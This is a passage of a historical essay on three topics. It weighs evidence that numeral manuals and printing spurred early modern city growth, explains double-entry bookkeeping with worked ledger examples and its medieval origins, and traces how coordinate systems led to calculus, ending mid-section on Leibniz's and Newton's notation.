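### The placebo test

Danna and colleagues tested whether learning of any kind helped cities grow by repeating the analysis with 681 Latin manuscripts of works by or attributed to the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. Scholars needed advanced arithmetic to understand these works, and many used Hindu-Arabic numerals, but not for trade. Cities with Ptolemy manuscripts grew no faster in the following century, and if anything slightly slower.

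The main version of this test is useful, but the version with an instrumental variable isn't, because distance hardly predicted where the Ptolemy manuscripts were. That version's estimate for the number of manuscripts was 21, with a standard error of 388, which is compatible with almost any effect.

The test makes it less likely that scholarship in general explains the result, but it does not rule out that growth attracted arithmetic teachers. A growing number of merchants in a town would want their sons taught to calculate exchange rates, but they would have no particular need for more copies of Ptolemy.

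### Did growing cities attract the teachers?

In Lyon, for example, trade fairs could have brought both the arithmetic teachers and the later growth. The city gained state-supported fairs in the 1460s, with favourable terms for foreign merchants, and Italian banking companies opened branches there. Arithmetic schools then multiplied as local merchants tried to catch up.

Measuring manuals a century before growth only partly solves the problem, since a boom that began in 1460 could easily continue after 1500. Comparing Lyon with itself in other centuries doesn't remove it either, because the fairs weren't a permanent feature of the city.

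Towns believed arithmetic was useful. In the fourteenth century, Pistoia justified its school by saying that merchants and artisans could not run their businesses properly without arithmetic. This suggests that the school met an existing need. Trade may well have created the demand for arithmetic, and arithmetic may then have helped trade expand, but the study can't separate the two effects.

Population is also an imperfect measure of prosperity. In this period, more people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew through migration. Migrants often came for better wages, but they also came to capitals, which grew about a third more than other cities when Danna and colleagues compared each city with itself over time. When a family moved from one town to another, the first town shrank as the second grew. Faster growth in the cities with manuals therefore does not show that Europe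 as a whole became richer.

### The digits or the schools?

Even if the manuals did mark a cause of growth, it may have been the schools more than the digits. Danna and colleagues treat a manual as a sign that a city had a school and a community of merchants with advanced skills. Pupils learned to convert currencies, divide profits and calculate interest, as well as to write the new numerals. According to Danna's *The spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals among practitioners in Italy and England* (2023), the schools also taught the counting board, although the surviving manuals almost always use the digits.

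The Ptolemy test suggests that the schools, rather than the numerals alone, helped cities grow, because scholars had the same numerals and their cities gained no measurable advantage. Historians have no group of schools that taught the same commercial problems using only counters, so they cannot measure what the digits added. The digits probably still made the teaching more effective, since they gave pupils a single way to write and calculate with any fraction.

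### Comparison with the printing press

Danna and colleagues adapted their use of distance from Jeremiah Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). Dittmar identified 205 cities that acquired a printing press between 1450 and 1500 and compared their growth with that of other cities. He also used distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press, as an instrumental variable.

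After allowing for size, location and other differences, Dittmar found that the early printing cities grew by an extra 0.19 log points between 1500 and 1600, making their populations in 1600 about 21% larger than they would otherwise have been. He estimates that printing accounted for 18% of city growth in that century, and says in his summary that the printing cities grew 60% faster than similar ones.

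Dittmar also checked whether these cities were already growing faster before printing could have helped them much, and found no clear advantage between 1400 and 1500. This makes his case stronger than the one for the manuals, because Danna and colleagues do not report a similar check for growth before the first manuals arrived. But most of the effect Dittmar found came from ports. In other cities, the advantage was modest and not statistically significant.

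Dittmar's explanation is that printing spread commercial skills, which were most valuable where transport was cheap. Printers issued hundreds of commercial arithmetics between 1480 and 1550, so the two studies partly measure the same thing. In their stricter comparisons, Danna and colleagues found no clear effect of printing once they accounted for the manuals. Their result may differ from Dittmar's partly because they included cities that acquired presses in the sixteenth century, while Dittmar counted only the early adopters.

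Later work by Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, which Danna summarizes, supports the idea that the content of books mattered. They found that printed business manuals, most of them practical arithmetics, had a causal effect on city growth, but found no robust relationship between growth and non-commercial books.

### What Danna's book adds

*The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals* (Danna, 2026) follows the merchants, schoolmasters and artisans who spread the digits, and is more informative about their reasons than about how much cities grew. According to a review in the Asian Review of Books, Danna explains the timing by differences in currency. Italian merchants had to deal with many currencies at once, while England had a unified silver coinage and so less need for the new arithmetic. The numerals therefore spread partly in response to trading conditions, which is another reason to doubt that they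 independently caused growth.

The reviewer goes far beyond this evidence in concluding that the numerals led to the Industrial Revolution taking place in Europe. Italian merchants were using the numerals more than two centuries before the first English manuals appeared, yet England industrialized first.

Danna's book also describes an effect that population figures would not measure. By the late sixteenth century, academic mathematicians were learning from the tradition of the merchants' schools, which taught boys to price silver in Genoa. Danna argues that learning from it led to the first major breakthroughs in European mathematical theory since antiquity.

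## What did double-entry bookkeeping make possible?

Double-entry bookkeeping let Italian bankers move money between customers without handling coins, and it let merchants check their own arithmetic and the accounts their branches sent home. Historians disagree about whether merchants also used it to decide what to trade, and nobody has managed to measure its effect on economic growth. The method did not depend on Hindu-Arabic numerals, since its first users still calculated with Roman ones, according to the economic historian Markus Denzel in *Bookkeeping as a ‘key technology’ of pre-modern commerce*.

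### One trade in the ledger

A ledger is a book with a separate account for each person, kind of goods or store of money that a merchant wants to track. Debits go on the left side of each account and credits on the right. The usual rule for beginners is to debit the account that receives something and credit the account that gives it. So the merchant debits the cash account when money comes in, and credits the lender's account when taking out a loan.

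Suppose a merchant with no money of his own borrows 100 ducats, buys a load of pepper for 80 and sells all of it for 110. His clerk makes these entries:

| Transaction | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows 100 ducats | Cash 100 | Lender 100 |
| Buys pepper for 80 | Pepper 80 | Cash 80 |
| Sells the pepper for 110 | Cash 110 | Pepper 110 |

The accounts then look like this:

| Account | Total debits | Total credits | Difference |
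|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 210 | 80 | 130 debit |
| Lender | 0 | 100 | 100 credit |
| Pepper | 80 | 110 | 30 credit |
| All accounts | 290 | 290 | 0 |

The pepper cost 80 ducats and brought in 110, and none is left, so the 30 in the pepper account is profit. To close the account, the clerk debits it by 30 and credits a profit-and-loss account by 30. He then moves the 30 from there to the capital account, which records the owner's stake in the business. In the final balance, 130 ducats of cash on the debit side equal the 100 owed to the lender plus the merchant's 30 on the credit side. (Interest and freight would reduce the profit, but the example leaves them out.)

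The profit is this easy to see only because the merchant sold everything. If he had sold half the pepper for 55 ducats, the account would have had 80 on one side and 55 on the other, which looks like a loss of 25. The clerk would have to value the unsold pepper, say at its cost of 40, to find that the merchant had made 15.

In a single-entry system, a clerk might record a sale as ten sacks of pepper out and 110 ducats in. Basu and Waymire (2020), in *The Evolution of Double-Entry Bookkeeping*, point out that sacks and ducats can't be added together, and that double entry requires a money value on both sides. A single-entry clerk could still calculate the profit, but would have to convert everything into money first.

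### Errors the balance reveals and misses

To check the ledger, the clerk adds up all the debits and all the credits, which should be equal. If he forgets to credit the lender, the debits total 290 and the credits 190. If he writes the 80 ducats paid for pepper as 8 in the cash account, the totals are 290 and 218. If he puts that 80 on the wrong side of the cash account, they are 370 and 210. The gap of 160 is twice the misplaced amount, which helps him find the error.

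But many mistakes leave the totals equal:

| Mistake | Debits and credits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the loan completely | 190 and 190 | The debt is missing |
| Enters the pepper's cost as 60 in both accounts | 270 and 270 | The profit looks like 50 |
| Debits the pepper's cost to the wool account | 290 and 290 | Pepper looks too profitable and wool not profitable enough |

Counting the money in the chest would expose the missing loan and the wrong price, because the ledger would show 30 or 150 ducats of cash instead of 130. It would not expose the mix-up between pepper and wool.

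Wrong valuations are harder to catch. Toms (2016), in *Double entry and the rise of capitalism*, discusses an old textbook example in which a merchant exchanges wool for pepper and must estimate the pepper's value. If he estimates badly, or somebody has lied about the grade of the wool, the same wrong figure goes on both sides and the books still balance. Denzel contrasts two rival merchants in sixteenth-century Augsburg. Anton Fugger regularly marked down his assets, while Ambrosius Höchstetter seems to have adjusted his accounts in his own favour.

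### Bankers without enough coins

The oldest known evidence of double entry is four surviving pages from a ledger that Florentine bankers kept at a fair in Bologna in May 1211. They contain more than 160 entries in 44 accounts. In *The emergence of double entry bookkeeping*, the accounting historian Alan Sangster found one clear case in which both halves of a transaction survive. The credit entry ends with a note that the clerk had posted the debit above, and the matching debit is in the account directly above. For most other entries, the matching account was on a page that is now lost.

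Sangster thinks the bankers developed the method because there weren't enough good coins. A payment of eight pounds took at least 1,920 silver denari, and the person receiving them had to check every one. Moneychangers began to accept coins as deposits and make payments by changing the figures in their books. If a tanner owed a cloth dealer money and both had accounts with the same banker, the banker could debit the tanner and credit the dealer. He had to record both entries, because otherwise one customer's account would contain no proof of the transfer.

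The law gave bankers another reason to keep careful records. At large regional fairs they lent to strangers, who might deny the debt or refuse to pay. Many entries from 1211 therefore name witnesses or guarantors. Merchants ran special courts at the fairs, and Sangster argues that these courts accepted a ledger as evidence only if the banker had kept it in the customary way. In 1245 the Bologna bankers' guild required members to transfer a customer's balance to another account on request, or pay it in coins, within two days of the end of a fair.

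Sangster believes that bankers were already using double-entry bookkeeping in the twelfth century, partly because the 1211 ledger seems too well developed to be a first attempt. He also points out that Pisa had a merchants' court at its fair by 1164. His guess is reasonable, but no double-entry ledger from that century survives.

Denzel dates full double entry to Florence around 1300. Sangster and Denzel disagree mostly about how to define it. Sangster counts any record with paired debits and credits, while Denzel also expects the ledger to show where to find the matching entry and to have separate accounts for particular goods or kinds of business. Two Florentine firms with branches in France kept ledgers in 1296 and 1299 that meet stricter definitions, and by then both firms were recording all their transactions this way.

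### Pacioli and the spread of the method

Luca Pacioli, a Franciscan friar and mathematician, published the first printed description of double entry in his *Summa*, a large book on mathematics that appeared in Venice in 1494. He described a method that Venetian merchants already used. Benedetto Cotrugli had written about it decades earlier, but his book was not printed until the 1570s. Pacioli's book helped make the Venetian version of double entry standard, and from the 1540s others wrote manuals in several languages.

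*Bookkeeping Textbooks*, a page about early printed manuals, says that those by Pacioli and his follower Domenico Manzoni were some decades behind the practice of the most sophisticated Venetian merchants. It suggests that Manzoni's elaborate manual may have been meant for readers outside Venice.

Merchants had carried the method abroad long before they could read about it in print. Hilpolt Kress of Nuremberg was setting debits against credits in a book he kept in Venice around 1390, and merchants in Burgos were using double entry by 1465. The Welser company, a large trading firm from southern Germany, was keeping Italian-style books in Antwerp by 1525 but did not adopt them at its headquarters until 1554. Denzel suggests that the headquarters may have switched partly because the firm was hiring foreign clerks who knew only the Italian system.

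Sangster (2025), in *The Diffusion of Double Entry Bookkeeping before 1800*, argues that merchants had to use double entry to settle debts at the international fairs that Italian merchant-bankers controlled, and that the practice then spread to Amsterdam and London. If he is right, printed manuals contributed to a change already under way.

### Did merchants use it to find their profits?

The German economist Werner Sombart argued in 1902 that double entry expressed the rational outlook of Italian merchant-bankers and that, by measuring profit better, it had helped capitalism grow. The sociologist Max Weber also tied bookkeeping to capitalism, but treated it as one part of a wider process of rationalization that also included predictable law and free labour.

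From 1949 the economist Basil Yamey argued against this view. He thought most merchants knew their trades so well that they had little need for a figure for total profit. They also calculated it irregularly. Richard Dafforne's English manual of 1636 described preparing a general balance when the ledger was full, or when the merchant died or went out of business. Yamey called the profit-and-loss account itself a "hotch-potch", with many entries unrelated to business gains and losses.

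In passages that Denzel cites, Yamey valued double entry for keeping information complete and orderly and for finding arithmetical mistakes. His disagreement with Sombart was about profit. Yamey's critics sometimes make his position sound more extreme than it was. For example, Picciaia, Mari and Sangster (2026), in *Sedentary Merchants, Agents, and Double Entry Accounting*, describe him as believing that double entry served no useful purpose before the nineteenth century.

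The evidence on that point mostly supports Yamey. Toms finds no sign that businesses compared their total profit with their total capital much before 1800, or even 1850. Investors need that comparison to tell whether their money would earn more elsewhere, since a profit of 30 ducats is excellent on a capital of 100 but poor on a capital of 10,000. Even Picciaia and colleagues, who disagree with Yamey about the value of double entry, say that merchants before 1800 rarely calculated profit and never did so accurately.

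Denzel points to important exceptions. The Alberti firm of Florence calculated its profits periodically in the first half of the fourteenth century, and some of the Fuggers' calculations ran to more than 100 pages. He asks why merchants would have done so much work if they had no use for the result. One answer is that partners had to divide the profits when their contract ended. This explains why they needed an accurate total, but doesn't show that they used the total to choose their next trade.

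### Could a merchant supervise agents from his desk?

Frederic Lane, a historian of medieval Venice, argued that double entry also helped merchants keep control when they traded through agents abroad. Merchants had once travelled with their goods, but many later stayed at home and relied on agents. This created what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the agent knows more than the merchant and may have different interests.

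Suppose the merchant sends his 80 ducats' worth of pepper to an agent in Bruges. He debits an account for that shipment and leaves it open until the agent reports the sale. Even with twenty shipments in different ports, he can see which agents have not yet reported a sale. But if the agent sells the pepper for 130 ducats, reports 110 and keeps 20, the merchant's ledger still balances and doesn't reveal the theft.

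Yamey made essentially this objection, that a merchant's own books could not stop a distant agent from being dishonest or wasteful. Denzel replies that merchants could check an agent's accounts against what they knew about prices and exchange rates. The Fuggers took action against Andreas Hyrus, their agent in Spain, who had falsified invoices, embezzled money and traded on his own account. His case shows that a firm could hold an agent to account, but not how many others got away with fraud. It also suggests that double entry worked best together with information from outside the ledger.

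Picciaia and colleagues offer new evidence for Lane's view from a manual that Alvise Casanova published in Venice in 1558. The manual is good evidence of what people at the time thought double entry was for, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that double entry had no serious purpose before 1800. It is weaker evidence of how many merchants followed its advice, or whether their agents behaved better as a result.

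### A way to discover profitable trades

Basu and Waymire revive part of Sombart's argument by looking at the profit on each trade instead of the profit of the whole firm. The merchant in the example doesn't have to close every account in the ledger to see that pepper earned 30 ducats. If he also has accounts for wool and sugar, he can compare their profits and put more money into whatever earns most. Basu and Waymire argue that firms that did this found good opportunities sooner and were more likely to survive, so double entry gradually replaced single entry.

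Several writers of the time recommended this use. Pacioli warned that merchants who did not record the value of traded goods would have great difficulty learning their profit or loss. In 1607 the Flemish mathematician Simon Stevin made a similar point about separate accounts. In 1777 a writer named Thompson said a merchant needed to know the gain or loss on each article to decide "what branches to pursue, and which to decline".

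Yamey disputed this too, arguing that past results are a good guide to future trades only if prices and costs are fairly stable. If the merchant made 30 ducats because a rival's ship had sunk, he might lose money by buying twice as much pepper next year. Double entry's advantage over single entry is also easy to exaggerate. In the third century BC, an Egyptian farm manager named Zeno ran a 7,000-acre estate with daily single-entry records of grain and other goods, and many other large organizations operated profitably without double entry.

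Basu and Waymire present their explanation as a hypothesis and propose testing it by tracing when firms switched bookkeeping systems and by running experiments in which people trade with either single-entry or double-entry records. It seems more plausible for a firm with many products than for a merchant who dealt in a few goods and could remember how each had sold. So it may better explain why later manufacturers kept using double entry than why bankers adopted it in 1211.

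### Accounts that made a business look rational

Bruce Carruthers and Wendy Espeland argued in *Accounting for Rationality* (1991) that double entry was also a form of rhetoric. Balanced accounts could persuade others that a merchant was honest and his business rational, whether or not he used the figures to make decisions. This would explain why merchants took the trouble to keep such books even though they often used only part of what the method offered.

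The sociologist James Aho extended the argument to religion. He thought that fifteenth-century merchants used double entry to defend profits that the Church might otherwise have condemned as immoral. Commonplace's *bookkeeping as ideology* similarly argues that balanced accounts made an unstable market economy look orderly and certain in the nineteenth-century United States.

However, merchants kept their ledgers secret. The Medici bank even required the return of all business papers when a contract ended, so that outsiders couldn't read them. The audience for this rhetoric must therefore have been small, mainly partners and judges. They were important people to persuade, but accounts could persuade a judge only if he believed they were reliable, so the rhetorical explanation depends partly on the practical one.

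People also used double entry where there was no commercial profit to find or defend. Genoa's government kept double-entry accounts by 1340, after a law of 1327 required officials to follow the bankers' method. The historian Richard Goldthwaite has studied the use of double entry in Florentine household accounts, and *Bookkeeping, but not for profit* (Lusiani, Pancot and colleagues, 2023) describes a special form of it at a sixteenth-century Venetian charity. Banks, governments and charities all needed to know who had received money and what had happened to it, and this need explains the early spread of double entry better than profit does.

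### What people built on it

Historians can document that people used double entry together with several later commercial practices. Whether those practices depended on it is often conjecture.

| Practice | Documented | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Linked branch accounts | Large firms combined the accounts of their branches | Agents became more honest |
| Bills of exchange | Bankers recorded and settled bills in double-entry ledgers | Bills could not have spread without double entry |
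| Company accounts | Partners used ledgers to divide profits | Double entry led to joint-stock companies |
| Audit | Firms checked balances and branch valuations | Modern outside audits grew out of these checks |

The Great Ravensburg Trading Company, a leading German firm of the fifteenth century, kept systematic accounts at its headquarters and branches. From the 1470s it took inventories every three years and balanced its accounts to find its profit or loss, although it left out general and administrative costs. According to Denzel, the company could use these accounts to plan how to invest its capital.

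A bill of exchange is a written order in which one person asks another to pay a third. Suppose a Florentine merchant wants to buy wool in Bruges:

1. He gives 100 florins to a banker in Florence. The banker debits cash and credits his Bruges branch.
2. The banker writes a bill telling the branch to pay the wool seller the same value in Flemish money.
3. The branch pays the seller, debits the Florence office and credits cash.

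The Florence office now owes the Bruges office 100 florins, and each has recorded the debt from its own side. If a customer in Bruges later wants to pay someone in Florence, the banker can arrange a bill in the other direction to cancel the debt.

Bills of exchange and bookkeeping probably developed together. Merchants were writing their own bills by the mid-1260s, and notaries had drawn up formal documents for the same purpose before that, so exchange contracts are older than the ledgers of the 1290s. Denzel thinks that bills and marine insurance created a need for better bookkeeping, which then helped trade expand.

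The best evidence of what the combination could do comes from the Salviati bank in Lyon. Nadia Matringe analysed 7,239 of the bank's transactions with 209 business partners between 1544 and 1547, and describes the results in LSE Business Review. The partners sent each other copies of their accounts by letter and checked them before entering the figures in their own ledgers. Many payments existed only as entries in these ledgers, and Matringe found no correlation between the bank's debts and its cash reserves.

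Lyon held four fairs a year, and merchants made payments only during them. Any balance left at the end of a fair had to be settled in cash or carried over to the next with interest. Bankers began quoting an interest rate for these balances, and people with no other business at the fairs started lending and borrowing there. Matringe concludes that this international deposit market was a consequence of double entry. The records clearly show that the market operated through the ledgers, but the timetable of the fairs also helped create it. Some bankers also used double entry to hide illegal deals, such as selling bills at forbidden rates.

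Payments in bankers' books increased the amount of money available for trade at a time when Europe was short of precious metals. From the late sixteenth century, public banks in cities such as Venice and Amsterdam offered merchants the same service. Their basic method was still the one the Florentine bankers had used in 1211, debiting one customer and crediting another.

Double entry and companies influenced each other. Partners had long needed a ledger to divide their profits, and the joint-stock companies of the seventeenth century also had to calculate dividends for investors. Denzel thinks this encouraged more firms to use double entry and to balance their books every year. Toms goes further and suggests that accounting may change mainly in response to new kinds of ownership and assets, which would make it more an effect of capitalism than a cause.

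Internal checks also became more thorough. From 1546, after closing their balance sheet, the Fuggers prepared a separate control statement, called a *proba*, to review the figures and correct the profit or loss if necessary. Anton Fugger paid particular attention to his branches' inventories, because branches often overstated the value of their goods, an error that can't be found by checking that the totals match.

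Denzel believes that all this contributed indirectly to European growth by reducing the risks of long-distance trade and helping firms survive crises, though he says nobody can measure the contribution. His most direct evidence is that when several southern German companies went bankrupt in the sixteenth century, experienced merchants blamed poor bookkeeping. They may have been right, but financial trouble could also have caused the poor bookkeeping, since a merchant who is losing money has good reasons to put off balancing his books.

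## What further inventions did coordinate systems make possible?

Coordinate systems let mathematicians study curves by manipulating equations, which helped lead to calculus within thirty years. Geometry in more than three dimensions and computer graphics also rely on coordinates. Isaac Newton's mechanics and the first statistical charts depended on them less than one might expect.

### Where a line meets a circle

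In the coordinate system taught in schools, x is how far a point lies to the right of a fixed origin and y is how far it lies above the origin. Negative values mean left and down. By Pythagoras's theorem, a point is 5 units from the origin exactly when x² + y² = 25, so this equation describes a circle. The equation y = x + 1 describes a straight line.

Both equations hold at any point where the line meets the circle, so x + 1 can replace y in the first:

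- x² + (x + 1)² = 25
- 2x² + 2x − 24 = 0
- x² + x − 12 = 0
- (x − 3)(x + 4) = 0

So x is 3 or −4, and the line meets the circle at (3, 4) and (−4, −3).

For a Greek geometer, drawing the line and the circle with a ruler and compass would have solved the problem, because the crossing points were the answer. Finding the distance between those points takes an extra idea, which is to draw a perpendicular from the circle's centre to the line. This cuts the chord in half, so the geometer can apply Pythagoras's theorem to the triangle formed by the perpendicular, half the chord and a radius. The perpendicular is 1/√2 long and the radius is 5, so half the chord is √(25 − ½), or about 4.95.

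This construction is as short as the algebra, but it works only for a circle. For the ellipse x² + 4y² = 25, the geometer needs a different construction, while the same substitution gives the points (1.4, 2.4) and (−3, −2).

### Coordinates without algebra, and algebra without coordinates

People used coordinates long before they combined them with algebra. In about AD 150, Ptolemy's *Geography* gave the latitude and longitude of some 8,000 places, but he had no equations to describe coastlines. In the fourteenth century, the French scholar Nicole Oresme drew what were in effect graphs, with a horizontal line for time and vertical lines for a body's speed at each moment. According to *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019), there is no evidence that he linked such figures to algebra.

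In 1591 François Viète introduced an algebra in which letters could stand for known as well as unknown quantities, and for lengths as well as numbers. Suppose a geometer has two lengths, a and b, and wants to find lengths x and y such that a/x = x/y = y/b. Then x² = ay and y² = bx, which together give x³ = a²b. If a is 1 and b is 2, x is the side of a cube with twice the volume of a unit cube. Finding that side was a famous Greek problem. Viète still expected a geometrical construction of x to follow the equation, which he regarded as only the first stage.

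Pierre de Fermat and René Descartes independently joined algebra to coordinates in the 1630s. Fermat built on Viète's algebra, according to the history of mathematics website MacTutor. His general principle, in the French translation in *Œuvres de Fermat*, is that whenever the final equation contains two unknown quantities, the end of one of them traces a straight line or a curve. He wrote this around 1636 but never published it.

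Descartes came to coordinates through an old problem from the Greek mathematician Pappus. Given four lines, the task is to find every point whose distances from two of them, multiplied together, have a fixed ratio to the product of its distances from the other two. The mathematician Golius urged Descartes to try it in 1631, and Descartes reported that it took him five or six weeks. He published his solution, which extended to any number of lines, in *La Géométrie* in 1637. The evidence for this origin, from his letters, is better than the evidence for the popular story, which *Descartes and His Coordinate System* repeats, that he thought of coordinates while watching a fly on the ceiling.

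### What Descartes did differently

Descartes chose a line already in the figure, measured x along it, and measured y from that line at whatever angle the problem gave, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Mathematics* (2011). He did not use the fixed perpendicular axes now named after him, although *A Survey of the Development of Geometry up to 1870* (2014) credits him with them. Lecture notes from Imperial College London add that he was reluctant to use negative coordinates, such as (−4, −3).

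Perhaps Descartes's most useful change was to the meaning of multiplication. Mathematicians traditionally treated the product of two lengths as a rectangle, so x² + x − 12 made no sense, because it adds a length to an area and then subtracts a number. Descartes treated the product as another length. Once he had chosen a unit, ab was the length that is to a as b is to 1. Every term in an equation could then be a length, so he could add them freely.

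He also classified curves by the degree of their equations, which is the largest number of unknowns multiplied together in any term. A line has degree 1 and a circle has degree 2. Fermat found that the curves of degree 2 are the conics, which the Greeks had made by slicing cones. *The Historical Development of Algebraic Geometry* (Dieudonné, 2018) describes how Newton later classified the curves of degree 3. By eliminating one unknown, Newton also found that curves of degree m and n cross at no more than mn points, provided they have no part in common. A line and a circle can therefore meet at most twice. Mathematicians would probably not have reached such a general result by drawing curves one at a time.

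Descartes told his friend Marin Mersenne that he would assume anyone else who solved Pappus's problem knew algebra. He was too confident about the four-line version, which Newton later solved in the *Principia* using only geometry. The argument that algebra was needed is stronger for many lines, because the ancients had no general method for them.

### Tangents

The next problem was to find tangents, the lines that touch a curve and show its direction at a point. If the line in the first example slides outwards, its equation becomes y = x + c, with c growing. The two crossing points move closer together until c reaches 5√2, or about 7.07, when the equation for x has two equal roots and the line is a tangent.

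Descartes used equal roots in a slightly different way. In a passage reproduced by the University of Oxford, he looks for a circle that touches the curve without cutting it. The line from the circle's centre to the point where they touch is perpendicular to the tangent. The method worked for any curve with a suitable equation, but the calculations were clumsy. The Dutch mathematician Jan Hudde found a better procedure, which appeared in the expanded Latin edition of *La Géométrie*.

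Newton read that edition as a student. Guicciardini (2016) writes in *A brief introduction to the mathematical work of Isaac Newton* that, "somewhat simplifying", Newton became a mathematician by studying it. Newton thought of a curve as the path of a moving point. On the curve y = x², if x increases by a tiny amount o, then y increases by (x + o)² − x² = 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives 2x + o, and because o is tiny, Newton could drop it and take 2x as the slope.

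Descartes supplied the equation but not the tiny increment. He allowed only finite equations and curves made by motions he thought the mind could grasp exactly, which excluded infinitesimals as well as the spiral and the cycloid (the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel). So Newton had to break Descartes's rules to extend his method. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley attacked the reasoning behind calculus. It does look suspicious to divide by the increment o, which requires that o not be zero, and then discard o as if it were zero.

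### Areas

Archimedes found the area of a segment of a parabola in the third century BC without coordinates. He drew the largest triangle he could inside the segment, then kept filling the gaps with smaller triangles. Each round added a quarter as much area as the one before, so the total area was 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... times that of the first triangle, or 4/3 of it.

Fermat, in *Sur la transformation et la simplification des équations de lieux*, remarked that Archimedes had used this kind of series for the parabola alone. In about 1659 he applied it to whole families of curves. In modern notation, to find the area under y = x² from 0 to a, he would divide the base at a, ra, r²a and so on, where r is slightly less than 1:

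1. The first rectangle has width a − ra and height a², so its area is a³(1 − r).
2. Each further rectangle has r³ times the area of the one before.
3. The areas add up to a³(1 − r)/(1 − r³), which simplifies to a³/(1 + r + r²).
4. As r approaches 1, the rectangles become thinner and the total approaches a³/3.

For y = x³, the ratio in the second step is r⁴ and the answer is a⁴/4. Fermat only had to change an exponent to handle each curve for which Archimedes would have needed a new argument.

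The method fails for the hyperbola y = 1/x, because all the rectangles have the same area and their total has no limit. But the equal rectangles show that multiplying x by a fixed factor always adds the same area under the curve, just as it always adds the same amount to the logarithm of x. Mathematicians therefore wanted a way to calculate areas under the hyperbola, even though Descartes had excluded the logarithmic curve, which represents those areas.

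### How the two problems became calculus

Calculus connects these problems by showing that finding slopes and finding areas are inverse operations. On a graph of speed against time, the area under the curve is the distance travelled. On a graph of distance against time, the slope is the speed. Since x³/3 has slope x², the area under y = x² from 0 to x must be x³/3, which we can find without adding up rectangles.

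Evangelista Torricelli, James Gregory and Isaac Barrow had already proved theorems relating the slopes of curves to the areas under them. Newton, and later Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, turned this relationship into a routine. In 1665 and 1666 Newton worked out the slopes for one equation after another and put them in tables. Anyone who wanted the area under a curve could then look for the curve's equation among the slopes and read the table backwards to find the equation for the area.

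Besides coordinates, Newton needed sums with infinitely many terms, which he took from John Wallis. These let him treat curves that have no finite equation. For example, 1/(1 + x) equals 1 − x + x² − x³ + ... when x is between −1 and 1. Finding the area under the curve term by term gives x − x²/2 + x³/3 − ..., which is the natural logarithm of 1 + x. Newton called such series "infinite equations" and applied the rules of ordinary algebra to them.

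People who reasoned with figures could therefore find the link between slopes and areas, but not the tables and series, which are made of equations. Of all the results in this history, the calculus of Newton and Leibniz builds most clearly on the work of Descartes and Fermat, though we can't know whether someone would have found another way to it.

### The *Principia* and its triangles

If mechanics had followed directly from calculus, Newton's *Principia* of 1687 should be full of equations. He wrote it mostly in the style of Euclid. Even time appears as an area, as *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015) explains. Newton's first proposition is that a body pulled towards a fixed centre S sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He proves it with triangles:

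1. In one short interval, the body moves in a straight line from A to B.
2. With no force, it would go the same distance again, to c. Triangles SAB and SBc have equal bases on the same line and the same apex, so their areas are equal.
3. Suppose the body gets a sudden pull towards S at B and ends up at C instead. The line from c to C is parallel to SB, so triangles SBc and SBC have the same base and height, and again equal areas.
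4. SAB and SBC are therefore equal, and this stays true as the intervals shrink and the path becomes a curve.

The last step is a limit, an idea from calculus, but the proof contains no coordinates or algebra.

Decades after publishing the *Principia*, Newton claimed that he had found most of its propositions by algebraic analysis and then rewritten them as geometry. *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) and *The Birth of Calculus* (2012) both report that no surviving manuscript supports this. Newton also had a motive to make the claim, because he was quarrelling with Leibniz over who had invented calculus. Still, for a few of the book's results, Newton assumes that the reader can find areas under curves, which he did by calculus and did not explain.

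Newton chose geometry partly for philosophical reasons. Guicciardini describes his growing dislike of Descartes and his worry that infinitesimals were not certain enough to support claims about nature. Newton also admired Christiaan Huygens, who in 1673 had used pure geometry to analyse pendulums that swing along a cycloid. In 1694 Newton told David Gregory that algebra was "fit enough to find out, but entirely unfit to consign to writing".

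The founding of mechanics therefore did not require coordinates on the page, but the people who developed it further mostly used Leibniz's form of calculus. The *Principia* left a discrepancy of a factor of two in the motion of the Moon's orbit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, mathematicians cleared up several such problems between the late 1730s and early 1750s, and what people now call Newtonian mechanics emerged during the eighteenth century.

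### Spaces of many dimensions

A point on a plane has two coordinates and a point in space has three, but algebra also works with four or more. The equation x² + y² + z² + w² = 25 describes the points at distance 5 from the origin in four-dimensional space. A person can find where a line meets this "sphere" by the same substitution as before, without being able to picture it.

Descartes had already thought of dimension more broadly than length, width and height, according to *Point-Dimension Theory (Part I)* (2022), but Camille Jordan's essay on geometry in n dimensions appeared only in 1875. Mathematicians had had the equations for more than two centuries by then, but they took time to accept that figures in more than three dimensions belonged to geometry. Coordinates seem close to indispensable here, at least as a starting point, because although four-dimensional figures can be described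 by axioms alone, people had little reason to try until algebra had given them examples.

### Charts and screens

Statistical charts have a weaker connection to Descartes. William Playfair's charts of money against years did not depend on equations, and Ptolemy's grid or Oresme's vertical lines would have been enough. Playfair mainly needed reliable trade figures, which governments had begun to collect. Algebra became important when people wanted to summarize the points on a chart. To find the straight line that best fits a set of data, a statistician writes the line as y = mx + b and calculates the m and b that make the errors smallest. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the standard method, least squares, in 1805.

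Computer graphics depend on coordinates because a computer stores shapes as numbers. To rotate a shape a quarter turn counterclockwise about the origin, a program replaces each point (x, y) with (−y, x), so (3, 4) moves to (−4, 3). To draw a shiny ball, many programs trace an imaginary ray of light for each dot on the screen and calculate where it hits a sphere. This is like finding where a line meets a circle, but in three dimensions, and the program solves it with the same kind of quadratic equation. Repeating the calculation millions of times for one picture also requires fast electronics, whose development had no particular connection to Descartes's *La Géométrie*.

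### Leibniz's *d* and Newton's dots

Newton and Leibniz used different notation for calculus. Leibniz first used the sign ∫ for areas in a manuscript of November 1675 and wrote dy/dx for the rate at which y changes as x changes. Newton eventually put a dot over a letter to show how fast a quantity changes with time.

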